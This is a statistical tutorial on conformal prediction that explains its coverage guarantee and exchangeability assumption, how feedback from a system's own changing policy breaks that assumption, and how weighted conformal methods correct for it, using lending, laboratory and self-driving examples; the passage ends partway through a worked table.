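# Conformal Prediction When the System's Own Policy Changes the Data

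## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the single answer of any predictive model into a set of answers, which contains the true one with a probability the user chooses beforehand. If a model forecasts tomorrow's peak electricity demand at 40 gigawatts, the method might return the interval from 37 to 43 gigawatts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method's earliest form to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, which Vovk, Gammerman and their students then developed into a general theory.

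Conformal prediction works with any model, from a neural network to a crude rule of thumb, and with any data distribution, even when the sample is small. A poor model produces large prediction sets, sometimes too large to be useful, but they still contain the true value with the stated probability. The only condition is exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the cases carries no information. A system can break this condition by changing its own policy (the rule by which it chooses actions or inputs).

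Each case consists of an input x, such as a weather report, and an answer y, such as the demand that followed. A nonconformity score s(x, y) measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for x. When answers are numbers, the usual score is the absolute error, the distance between y and the prediction. For a classifier, one common choice is the negative of the probability the model gives to the label, so that unlikely labels score high. Calibration data are labelled cases whose scores set the threshold for including an answer in the prediction set. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true answer. The target is 1 − α, so a user who wants 90% coverage sets α = 0.1.

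### Split conformal prediction

The version that most people use in practice fits the model once:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part. Fit the model on the training part and do not touch it again.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the n calibration cases, using their true answers.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
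4. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If the score is the absolute error and the 18th smallest error is 3 gigawatts, every interval will run from 3 gigawatts below the prediction to 3 above it. The width is constant because this score doesn't account for how noisy the answer is at x. Dividing the error by an estimate of that noise would give wide intervals for hard inputs and narrow ones for easy inputs. This would change the shape and size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee.

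Very small calibration sets are useless at this target. With eight scores, k is 9, but there is no ninth score to use as the threshold. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity and return every possible answer, which is valid but uninformative.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting wastes data because the model never learns from the calibration cases. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. For each candidate answer y, it pairs the new input with y, adds the pair to the n labelled cases, and refits the model on all n + 1. It then computes all n + 1 scores with the refitted model and keeps y if its score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n + 1, with k as before.

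*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) works through an example small enough to do by hand. In 1900, Emanuel Czuber's students produced a list of counts by drawing balls from an urn. The first 19 numbers lie between 10 and 22 and add up to 314, and the task is to predict the 20th with α = 0.05. The example has no inputs, and its model is just an average. For a candidate z, the score of each number is its distance from the mean of all twenty, including z. Here k = 19, so z stays in the set unless its distance is the largest of the twenty. This condition simplifies to 10 ≤ z ≤ 23.8, so the prediction is a whole number from 10 to 23. The 20th number was 16. R. A. Fisher's classical interval, which assumes a normal distribution, contains exactly the same whole numbers, so dropping that assumption did not make the prediction wider here.

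Most of the computation goes into refitting the model, which the procedure does at every point of a fine grid of possible answers when the answer is a real number. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, note shortcuts for a few methods, such as least squares.

Full conformal prediction also needs a fitting method that ignores the order of the cases, because comparing the old scores with the new one is fair only if the fit treats all n + 1 cases alike. The new case, with its candidate answer, always comes last. If a method memorises the answer to every case except the last and makes an ordinary prediction for that one, all n old cases score zero. The true answer to the new case almost always scores above zero, so the prediction set shrinks to the single predicted value. For a continuous answer, coverage is close to zero even with well-behaved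 data. Some real training procedures do depend on order, and Shafer and Vovk's simple remedy is to shuffle the cases before fitting.

Split conformal prediction meets this requirement trivially. Barber and colleagues describe it as full conformal prediction with a fitting method that returns the same already trained model whatever data it gets. Coverage holds if the calibration cases and the test case are exchangeable with one another given the training data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. A model trained on old or unrepresentative data may therefore be inaccurate and produce large sets, but this does not reduce coverage.

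### Exchangeability

A list of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence is a product and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, since exchangeable draws can be dependent. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two black ones, and two are drawn without replacement. The chance of red then black is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and the chance of black then red is 2/5 × 3/4, also 3/10. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but they are not independent, because drawing a red ball first lowers the chance that the second is red from 3/5 to 1/2.

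In an exchangeable sequence, one outcome can also make the same outcome more likely next time. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. But a first head raises the chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it suggests which coin was picked. De Finetti's theorem establishes that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were picked at random and the observations were then drawn independently from it. Finite exchangeable sequences, like the draws from the urn, need not behave this way.

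De Finetti, whose best-known essay is *La prévision* (1937), held that probabilities are degrees of belief and do not exist in the world. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) explains that, on this view, calling a sequence exchangeable means judging that its subscripts are uninformative, so knowing that a case came third rather than thirtieth provides no information. This judgement restricts a person's beliefs, but it may not match how the data actually behave.

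This reading helps users of conformal prediction because it turns the assumption into a question they can ask themselves, whether they know anything that sets the new case apart from the calibration cases. It is also a little dangerous, because ignorance makes the judgement easy. Someone who knows nothing about how the data arose may sincerely find the order uninformative, and for that person 90% is a coherent degree of belief. But anyone who wants the sets to contain the truth in 90% of actual repetitions needs the symmetry to hold in the process that produces the data.

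### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses ranks. For the split version, we treat the fitted model as fixed, so each case reduces to one number, its score. There are n calibration scores and one test score, which is the score of the new input paired with its true but still unseen answer. We assume for now that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. If we know the n + 1 values but not which case each belongs to, there are (n + 1)! ways to assign them to the cases.

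Under exchangeability all of these assignments are equally likely. This is the step that uses the assumption, and the only one that does.

Each slip goes to the test case in n! of the (n + 1)! assignments, so the test score equals that slip's value with probability n!/(n + 1)!, or 1/(n + 1). The test score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, and its rank is k or lower with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, that probability is at least 1 − α.

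The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the test score has rank k or lower. In that case, fewer than k calibration scores lie below the test score, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the true answer is included. At any higher rank, at least k calibration scores lie below the test score, so the k-th smallest is one of them and the true answer is excluded. This follows from counting alone and holds for any list of distinct numbers.

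With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.1, the test score takes each of 20 ranks with probability 1/20. The prediction set excludes the true value only when the rank is 19 or 20, so coverage is exactly 18/20. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores.

The argument also explains the n + 1 in the formula for k. With ten calibration scores and a target of 90% coverage, the method takes the tenth smallest score, because the test case adds an eleventh rank. The ninth smallest would cover 90% of the calibration cases, but its coverage for the test case would be 9/11, or about 82%.

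The same reasoning applies to full conformal prediction, using the scores from the refit in which the candidate y is the true answer. The refits for wrong candidates affect which wrong answers enter the set, but not coverage. Because the fit ignores the order of the cases, exchangeable cases yield exchangeable scores, so the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank, ties aside. Rank tests, a much older family of statistical procedures, rely on the same fact. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) reviews them alongside conformal prediction.

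There is a way to write the crucial step that shows what happens when the assumption is absent. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, begin with f, the joint probability density of all n + 1 cases in a particular order. Given the unordered collection of cases, the probability that a certain one of them is the test case is a ratio:

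(sum of f over the orderings that put this case last) ÷ (sum of f over all orderings)

The ratio follows from the definition of conditional probability, so the argument so far assumes only that the data have a density f. Exchangeability makes f equal for every ordering of the data, so f cancels and the ratio becomes a count of permutations, n! out of (n + 1)!. Without exchangeability, some cases are more likely than others to be the test case, and a valid threshold has to account for how much more likely they are. This requires knowledge of f or some substitute for it.

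### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage, an average over random draws of both the calibration data and the test case. It is the average coverage a user would get by collecting 19 new calibration cases for every prediction, which hardly anyone does. A typical user calibrates once, applies the same threshold to thousands of new cases, and would rather know the coverage that their particular calibration set gives.

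That number is random, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give its exact distribution for split conformal prediction. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, there are no ties, and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, then coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). Again, only ranks matter, so we can replace each score with its percentile in the true distribution of scores. These percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of the n calibration percentiles, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1).

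For 19 scores this is Beta(18, 2), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation about 0.065. About 8% of calibration sets give true coverage below 80%, and about 42% give coverage below the advertised 90%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation drops to just under 0.01. A cautious user can also raise the threshold to make low coverage unlikely, but having only 19 scores limits how much this helps. Even with the threshold set at the largest score, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 0.9 to the 19th power, or about 13.5%.

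The Beta result requires more than exchangeability. Suppose the scores are the numbers on twenty known cards, which someone shuffles and deals one at a time. The deal is exchangeable, and marginal coverage for the twentieth card is 18/20. But the first 19 cards determine the last one, so coverage given the calibration set is 1 in 90% of deals and 0 in the other 10%. Full conformal prediction can behave almost as badly even with independent data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the training data produce sets that miss nearly every future answer. Their score is artificial, and practical scores will often do better, but no general theorem rules the problem out.

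The guarantee applies to average coverage across inputs, not to each particular input. Suppose the target coverage, 1 − α, is 90%. If 80% of cases belong to one group and 20% to another, the method can meet this target with 95% coverage in the large group and only 70% in the small one. When there are only a few groups, this can be fixed by setting a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration scores. This fix isn't available for continuous inputs. A method could guarantee 90% coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, only in useless ways, such as returning all possible answers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise.

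The probability also applies to the procedure before any data are seen. Shafer and Vovk explain that one can safely offer 19 to 1 on a 95% set before seeing the data, but may want to withdraw the offer afterwards. In their example, the procedure uses 24 labelled plants to predict which of two iris species a 25th belongs to from the length of its sepal. The 25th plant had the longest sepal in the sample, too far from the average of either species for the 92% set to include it. The set was therefore empty and certain to be wrong. Over 1,000 random samples of 25 plants, though, the same procedure was right 918 times, and 49 of its 82 errors were empty sets.

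All of these limits apply when the data are exchangeable. Shafer and Vovk also ran the method on data that are not exchangeable, a standard collection of 9,298 images of digits from the US Postal Service. The last 2,007 images, which researchers usually keep for testing, differ systematically from the first 7,291. The method predicted each digit from all the earlier ones, with a target error rate of 5%. When Shafer and Vovk shuffled the images first, it erred on about 5% throughout. In the original order, it erred on 5% of the first 7,291 and 8% of the rest. They say that whether 8% is tolerable depends on the use. Randomly splitting old data also makes the cases exchangeable, so coverage measured on such a split will be close to the target even when the next real case comes from a different distribution.

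## How a changing policy breaks the assumption

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or its next inputs. A bank that lends to everyone with a credit score above 600 follows a policy, and so does a laboratory that picks its next compound by a weighted lottery. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) writes a policy as π(a | x), the probability of taking action a in context x. For the bank, this probability is always 0 or 1.

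A new policy can break exchangeability in two ways, and either can occur without the other. The test case may come from a different distribution than the calibration cases, or it may depend statistically on them.

### Easy and hard cases

Suppose a laboratory predicts how strongly compounds bind to a protein, and has calibrated its prediction sets on compounds picked at random. Of these, 80% resemble the model's training data and are easy to predict, while the other 20% are unfamiliar and hard. Every interval reaches 3 units either side of the prediction. It contains the true value for 98% of easy compounds and 58% of hard ones, so coverage is

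0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.784 + 0.116 = 0.90

The laboratory then decides to explore. It draws 70% of its new compounds from the unfamiliar group, still at random within each group, and coverage becomes

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.294 + 0.406 = 0.70

The model, the threshold and the way each compound binds are all unchanged, but the sets now miss three times as often. If h is the share of hard cases, coverage is 0.98 − 0.40h, so each extra ten points of hard cases lowers coverage by four points. A more cautious policy that selected only 10% hard cases would raise coverage to 94%. A change of policy therefore isn't always harmful, but the laboratory can no longer determine its coverage from the calibration.

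Widening the intervals to about 5.5 units either side of the prediction would restore 90% coverage if the errors in each group follow a normal distribution centred on zero. To calculate that width, the laboratory has to know the new share of hard cases and have enough hard cases in its calibration data to estimate how large their errors are.

Coverage already differed between the two groups before the policy changed, and the new policy lowered the average by giving more weight to the group with lower coverage. If the sets had covered 90% of each group, changing the mix of groups would not have affected the average. But no useful method can guarantee equal coverage at every input for every distribution, so this is not a general solution.

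Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a marginal guarantee may also fail on the test cases that a data-dependent rule selects. In an application to real house prices in *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023), intervals with a 90% target contained only 61.5% of the selected prices.

Now suppose the laboratory keeps hard cases at 20% on average, but lets its choice depend on the calibration result. The threshold varies with the compounds that happen to be in the calibration set. Say half of all calibration sets give narrower intervals, which cover 97% of easy cases and 48% of hard ones, and the other half give wider intervals, which cover 99% and 68%. The averages are still 98% and 58%. Narrow intervals look reassuring, so the laboratory takes 40% hard cases when it sees them and none when the intervals are wide. Coverage is then

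0.5 × (0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.48) + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.387 + 0.495 = 0.882

Averaged over calibration sets, the test case's distribution is exactly that of a calibration case. The loss of almost two points comes entirely from the dependence between the test case and the calibration set, because hard cases occur when the intervals are too narrow for them. A larger calibration set would reduce this loss, since the threshold would hardly vary.

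With very little calibration data, dependence between the calibration and test scores can push coverage far below its target, even if the scores have the same distribution. Suppose there is one calibration score, uniform between 0 and 1, and the target coverage is 50%. The threshold is then that score. If the test score is always 0.01 higher, wrapping round to zero when it passes 1, it is also uniform, but the prediction set contains the true answer only when the score wraps, which happens 1% of the time. No real policy could arrange this without knowing the test score in advance.

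Dependent data can still be exchangeable, as the draws from the urn were. But a policy that uses the calibration data to pick the test case gives that case a different role from the calibration cases, which can break exchangeability.

The same feedback can be described as a change in distribution or as dependence, depending on what we hold fixed. Once the laboratory has seen narrow intervals, 40% of its next compounds are hard, which is a different distribution. The feedback is purely dependence only when we average over calibration sets.

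### Split and full conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the model fitted on the training part may determine what the system does next. For example, the laboratory might test the compound with the highest predicted binding. That choice depends on the training data but not on the calibration cases. If we treat the training part as given, the model and the policy are fixed, and the calibration and test cases are independent draws from two different distributions. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) use this in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* to reduce the feedback problem to an ordinary change in the input distribution.

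Full conformal prediction has no separate calibration part, so if one old compound had a different measured value, the fitted model would change, and with it the policy and the next compound selected. As Fannjiang and colleagues put it, the old and new inputs are then "neither independent nor from the same distribution".

Under exchangeability, the joint density f cancels out of the coverage proof. When the policy chooses the test input, f includes the new policy's probability of choosing it, so swapping the test case with a calibration case changes f, and f no longer cancels. In the split version, given the training part, the size of that change depends only on the two inputs swapped. In the full version, the swap also changes the data from which the system derived its policy, so the policy's probabilities change too. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift when the distribution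 of the answer given the input stays fixed.

Split conformal prediction also loses its independence if the calibration scores influence the choice of policy. An engineer might compute prediction sets under ten candidate policies and deploy the one whose sets look best. That policy is likely to be one for which the calibration errors happened to be small. According to *Conformal Policy Control*, earlier conformal methods can describe the uncertainty of a fixed policy, but using their prediction sets to select a policy adds a dependence that voids their guarantee.

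Repeated updates have the same effect. Each round's results join the data, and the next policy depends on them. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a policy change that doesn't depend on the observed data, such as a new lending rule that takes effect on a date set by law. After several adaptive rounds, the calibration cases come from several policies, each shaped by earlier results, so they are usually not exchangeable even with one another.

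### Four routes of feedback

A policy breaks the assumption most directly by choosing the inputs. Fannjiang and colleagues study protein design, where an engineer fits a model to measured sequences and uses it to propose fitter ones. Their data covers two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations, so the true fitness of any design was known. The model was trained on a random sample of these sequences, and the policy then picked a new sequence with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness), where λ sets how strongly the policy favors high predictions.

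At λ = 0, the policy does not use the model's predictions and picks sequences at random, as in the training sample. At λ = 6, a sequence with a predicted fitness 0.5 higher than another's is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be chosen. Measured fitness ranges from about 0 to 1.7. Larger values of λ move the designs away from the training data and favour sequences whose fitness the model overestimates, because those are among the sequences with high predictions. The policy does not change the fitness of any given sequence.

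People are different because they can react to the policy. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) give a simple model of a bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off score. A loan may make default less likely by providing cash, or more likely by adding to the borrower's debts. Suppose a loan raises the chance of default by five percentage points, and the bank lowers its cut-off from 600 to 580. Applicants between 580 and 600 have the same scores as before, but their chance of default is now five points higher. The old calibration data reflect the lower chance of default, and giving some inputs more weight than others cannot correct that. Prediction that alters what it predicts is called performative prediction.

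People near a physical system can also react to what it does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car near a pedestrian. A pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car moves differently from one who sees the car accelerate, so pedestrian paths recorded under one driving plan are not exchangeable with those under another.

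In the car example, the prediction set itself can also change how pedestrians behave. The set is a tube around the pedestrian's predicted path, and the car must keep a safe distance from all of it. Suppose the tube has a radius of 2 metres, and data collected with this radius show that 90% of pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of the predicted path. The engineers therefore shrink the radius to 1.2 metres. The car now passes closer and people swerve more, so the new tube covers fewer than 90% of them, and 90% coverage would need a radius of 1.5 metres. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since the radius determines the plan, the plan affects the pedestrians, and their behaviour determines the radius.

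Prediction sets can reduce their own coverage even when nobody reacts to them. For example, a doctor might have a prediction set for the outcome of each of two treatments and pick the treatment whose worst plausible outcome is better. Only the chosen treatment's outcome occurs. If each treatment's sets miss the outcome for 10% of patients, the misses fall on different patients, and the doctor always picks the treatment with the overoptimistic set, then the sets for the chosen treatments miss for 20% of patients. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore requires "policy-coupled" coverage, which must hold for the outcome of the action that the sets lead to.

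A policy can also determine which outcomes are observed. A bank sees repayment only for the loans it makes. In the lending data in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), 44.9% of applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. How the other 55.1% of applicants would have done is unknown. If the bank's prediction sets have 90% coverage on the loans it made, then without further assumptions, coverage over all applicants could be anything from 40%, if the sets are wrong for everyone else, to 96%, if they are right for everyone else. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives such ranges for the risk of large losses.

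Here the calibration data can be unrepresentative even if the applicants never change. How unrepresentative they are depends on what information the bank used in its decisions. If it used only the recorded inputs, plus chance, then borrowers and rejected applicants with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes. The two groups then differ only in how their inputs are distributed, although the data still contain no outcomes for the kinds of applicant that the bank always rejects. But if a loan officer also relied on something noticed in an interview and never recorded, borrowers and rejected applicants with identical files can differ in their chance of repaying. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this concern about judges, who often know more about a defendant than is recorded in the data.

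In some systems, the true outcome is observed only if the prediction set contains it. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of document search, where a user can confirm the right document only if it is among those retrieved. Every confirmed case is therefore one that the set covered. If the sets cover 90% of all cases and a designer recalibrates using only the confirmed cases, again aiming for 90%, true coverage drops to 81%, and after another round to about 73%.

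In real systems, the policy often affects the data in several ways at once. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them, and its decision may also change their later behavior.

### When the guarantee survives

A new policy matters only if it changes the joint distribution of the calibration and test cases. Some systems change their policy constantly without changing that distribution. For example, a city that uses rainfall forecasts to send out road crews could revise its dispatch rules every morning without affecting the rainfall. If the forecast errors were exchangeable under the old rules, they would still be exchangeable under the new ones.

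The same would be true of the car if pedestrians paid no attention to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe earlier work on safe planning that makes this assumption. Under it, old and new walking paths are exchangeable however often the plan changes, even though the planner uses the calibrated radius. A policy that depends on the calibration data is therefore harmless as long as its actions don't affect the cases or which ones are recorded. Traffic forecasts can fail this condition, because if enough drivers change route in response to a congestion forecast, the congestion may never appear.

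If the policy does affect the data, freezing it can restore the guarantee. The operator stops all updates, collects new cases under the frozen policy, and calibrates on those. The new calibration cases and the next test case then come from the same distribution, so the old one no longer matters. Mahrous and Di Pietro require the operator to draw the calibration sample after fixing the predictor, because the split guarantee can fail if the sample helped to shape the predictor.

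This remedy has practical limits. A bank that predicts defaults within five months must wait at least five months for its calibration data. It also needs outcomes for the whole population that its prediction sets are meant to cover, and freezing the policy does not provide these if the bank still lends only to some applicants. If people need time to adjust to a policy, cases from the first weeks may also differ from later ones.

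A new threshold can also become outdated when the operator uses it to control the system. Suppose engineers record pedestrian paths while a car follows a fixed plan, and calculate a radius that is valid for that plan. If they then feed the radius into the planner, the car drives differently, and the radius was calibrated for a policy that is no longer in use. Recalibration is safe when people only read the resulting sets, but when the sets control the system, each recalibration can change the policy and make another recalibration necessary.

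### A fixed policy with time-dependent data

Data can fail to be exchangeable even when the policy never changes. A thermostat may follow the same rule for years, but the heat it adds today affects tomorrow's temperature, so consecutive readings are related and shuffling them would destroy a real pattern. The exact conformal guarantee then does not apply, although coverage is often still close to the target.

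Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, tested this with a simulated series in which each value is λ times the previous one plus independent noise. Here, a λ closer to 1 means that past values affect the series for longer. They predicted each value from the 11 before it, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 10,000 simulations, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99, whether the model was a neural network, a random forest or gradient boosting. An earlier version, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022), reports 81% at λ = 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. The correlation between two values d steps apart is λ to the power d, so it halves every 69 steps at 0.99 but only about every 6,900 at 0.9999. At 0.9999, a calibration set of ordinary size may cover just one phase of a slow swing, and the test case may fall in another.

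The theory relies on two properties. The series must be stationary, which means that any stretch of it has the same distribution whenever it starts, and its memory must fade. Oliveira and colleagues then prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_train

For a threshold that depends only on the training data, the share of calibration scores below it is within ε_cal of the true probability, except with probability δ_cal. The calibrated threshold is therefore unlikely to be far too low. The last term, ε_train, bounds the difference between the test score's chance of falling below such a threshold and the chance for a case independent of the training data. If memory fades fast enough, all three terms are small when the calibration set is large and the test case is well separated from the training data. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2026) go further and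 sharply characterise coverage for stationary series with fading memory.

A fixed policy can satisfy both conditions, since the system and its surroundings may settle into a stable pattern from which the calibration data are drawn. Changing the policy replaces that pattern. Oliveira and colleagues also have a theorem for changing distributions, which further subtracts from the bound the total variation distance between the distributions of the test case and a randomly chosen calibration case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

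For the laboratory that went from 20% to 70% hard compounds, this distance is 0.5, so the strongest guarantee the theorem can give is 40% coverage, although actual coverage is 70%. The guarantee is this low because it must also hold for sets that miss every added hard case and cover every easy case it replaced. The user also needs to know the distance or an upper limit on it, and the old calibration data alone provide neither.

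The term ε_train can also be large under feedback. It is small when the test case behaves almost as if it were independent of the training data. But when a protein engineer selects a sequence because the fitted model rates it highly, the model's errors on the training data influence that choice.

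## Correcting for one policy change whose probabilities are known

The laboratory that raised its share of hard compounds from 20% to 70% knows exactly how it changed the mix, so it can correct its prediction sets without measuring new compounds. Hard compounds are underrepresented in the old calibration data, but the laboratory can give each one more weight.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a method with a coverage guarantee. It gives each case a likelihood-ratio weight:

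w(x) = probability of x under the new policy ÷ probability of x under the old policy

For continuous inputs, densities take the place of probabilities. An easy compound has weight 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and a hard one has weight 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The method is split conformal prediction with a different threshold:

1. Compute the score and the weight of each of the n calibration cases.
2. Add an imaginary score of infinity, with the weight of the new input.
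3. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, and stop when the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 calibration compounds, 800 easy and 200 hard. The easy compounds have a total weight of 300 and the hard ones 700, so a new hard compound brings the overall total to 1,003.5. The scores above the threshold may hold at most a tenth of that, or 100.35. The imaginary score takes up 3.5, which leaves room for 27 hard compounds. If the largest errors all belong to hard compounds, the threshold is the 28th largest error, whereas the unweighted method would use the 100th largest. With normally distributed errors, this raises the threshold from 3 units to about 5.5, as the laboratory needed. The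 threshold also varies slightly with the new input, since for an easy compound it would be the 29th largest error.

The proof starts from the same ratio as before, which uses the joint density f to give each case's probability of being the test case. This time f does not cancel completely. Under covariate shift with independent cases,

f = (product over all n + 1 cases of the old density of x times the density of y given x) × w(x of the last case)

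The product in brackets is the same in every order, so it cancels, leaving the case's own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The ranks are no longer equally likely, but their probabilities are known, and the test score falls at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Putting the test case's weight at infinity doesn't affect this, because raising a score that is already above the threshold doesn't move the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues call data "weighted exchangeable" when its density factors in this way.

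The cancellation requires the answer to have the same distribution given the input under both policies. Otherwise, a second ratio would be left over. The old policy must also have been able to pick every input that the new one can pick, or w would divide by zero. The user needs to know w only up to a constant factor, since any such factor drops out in step 3.

A laboratory that changes its own selection rule can calculate the ratio from that rule, whereas a hospital whose patients have changed must estimate it. The laboratory doesn't even need the probability of each compound. It picks at random within the easy and hard groups, so only the two group shares matter, however complicated the chemistry. Tibshirani and colleagues make the same point about a shift in a population's ancestry that also changes its mix of genes. The weights then need only the ratio for ancestry, which is far easier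 to estimate than a ratio for thousands of genetic measurements.

They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of airfoils, the cross-sections of aircraft wings. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a shift, they resampled the test cases with probabilities that depended on two of the five inputs. The target coverage was 90%, and the unweighted sets covered 82.2% of the shifted cases while the weighted sets covered 90.8%.

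Those weights were exact, but Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. This requires new inputs but not their answers. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. The test favored logistic regression, which assumes exactly the form of shift they had built in. The random forests sometimes assigned an input a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap the probabilities. Some of the resulting intervals were much longer.

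What an error in the weights can cost has a simple bound. Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès proved in 2021 that coverage falls below the target by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, and Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, extended the result to changes in how a system acts. Suppose the laboratory thinks its new policy picks 60% hard compounds when it really picks 70%. It uses weights of 0.5 and 3 instead of 0.375 and 3.5, and the bound is

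½ × (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1

The guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. Actual coverage would be about 88% with normally distributed errors, but the laboratory could know that only if it knew the true share.

### Too little overlap

Weighting makes the threshold depend mostly on the 200 hard compounds, so the 1,000 calibration cases carry less information than before. A common rule of thumb for the effective number is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

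1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) = 1,000,000 ÷ 2,562.5 ≈ 390

Average coverage is still at least 90%, but it varies more from one calibration set to the next. By this rule, its standard deviation rises from just under 1 percentage point to about 1.5. The rule worked well on the airfoil data. Coverage varied more with weights than without, and Tibshirani and colleagues found nearly the same spread as with weights when they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only the effective number of calibration cases.

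If the new input's own weight is more than a fraction α of the total, the weights on the calibration scores add up to less than 1 − α of it, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. Suppose there are 20 calibration compounds, 16 easy and 4 hard, whose weights add up to 20. A new hard compound adds 3.5, which is about 15% of the new total, so the threshold for its 90% set is infinite. A new easy compound still gets a finite threshold. Without weights, nine calibration compounds would be enough to give either one a finite threshold.

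These infinite sets are appropriate, because four hard compounds are too few to show how large the errors on hard compounds can be. They also make the method of little use for a policy with no randomness. Suppose the old policy chose uniformly among 8,192 compounds and the new one always chooses the compound with the highest prediction. That compound has a weight of 8,192 and every other has a weight of zero. Unless the calibration data include that compound, all the weight is at infinity.

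### When the data determine the policy

So far, the new policy has been fixed independently of the calibration cases. In full conformal prediction, it often depends on them, which creates feedback covariate shift. Fannjiang and colleagues define this as a setting where the old cases are independent draws from one distribution and determine the distribution of the test input, regardless of their order. The distribution of the answer given the input stays the same.

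Let p̃(x; D) be the probability that the system picks x after deriving its policy from the data D, and p(x) the probability under the old policy. In the joint density, the last case contributes the ratio p̃(x; D)/p(x), where D is the other n cases. Swapping the test case with old case i therefore does two things. It makes x_i the chosen input, and it puts the test case into the data behind the policy. The correct weight for case i is

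p̃(x_i; the old data with case i taken out and the test case put in) ÷ p(x_i)

Ordinary weights would use the system's actual derived policy for every case. The system derived that policy from data that include case i, so the weight for case i describes a history in which the model was trained on case i before selecting it. No ordering of the n + 1 cases produces such a history, so the proof fails.

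Full conformal prediction tries every candidate for the test case's unknown answer, so each candidate gets its own set of weights. A small example shows how much these weights can differ. Suppose a laboratory used to choose between two families of compounds, A and B, with equal probability. It now gives probability 0.9 to the family with the higher average measurement and 0.1 to the other. It has measured two compounds from A, at 5 and 1, and one from B, at 4, so B has the higher average. The new compound comes from B.

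| Case | Ordinary weight | Correct weight if the new compound measures 2 | Correct weight if it measures 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, measured 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A, measured 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| B, measured 4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| New compound from B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

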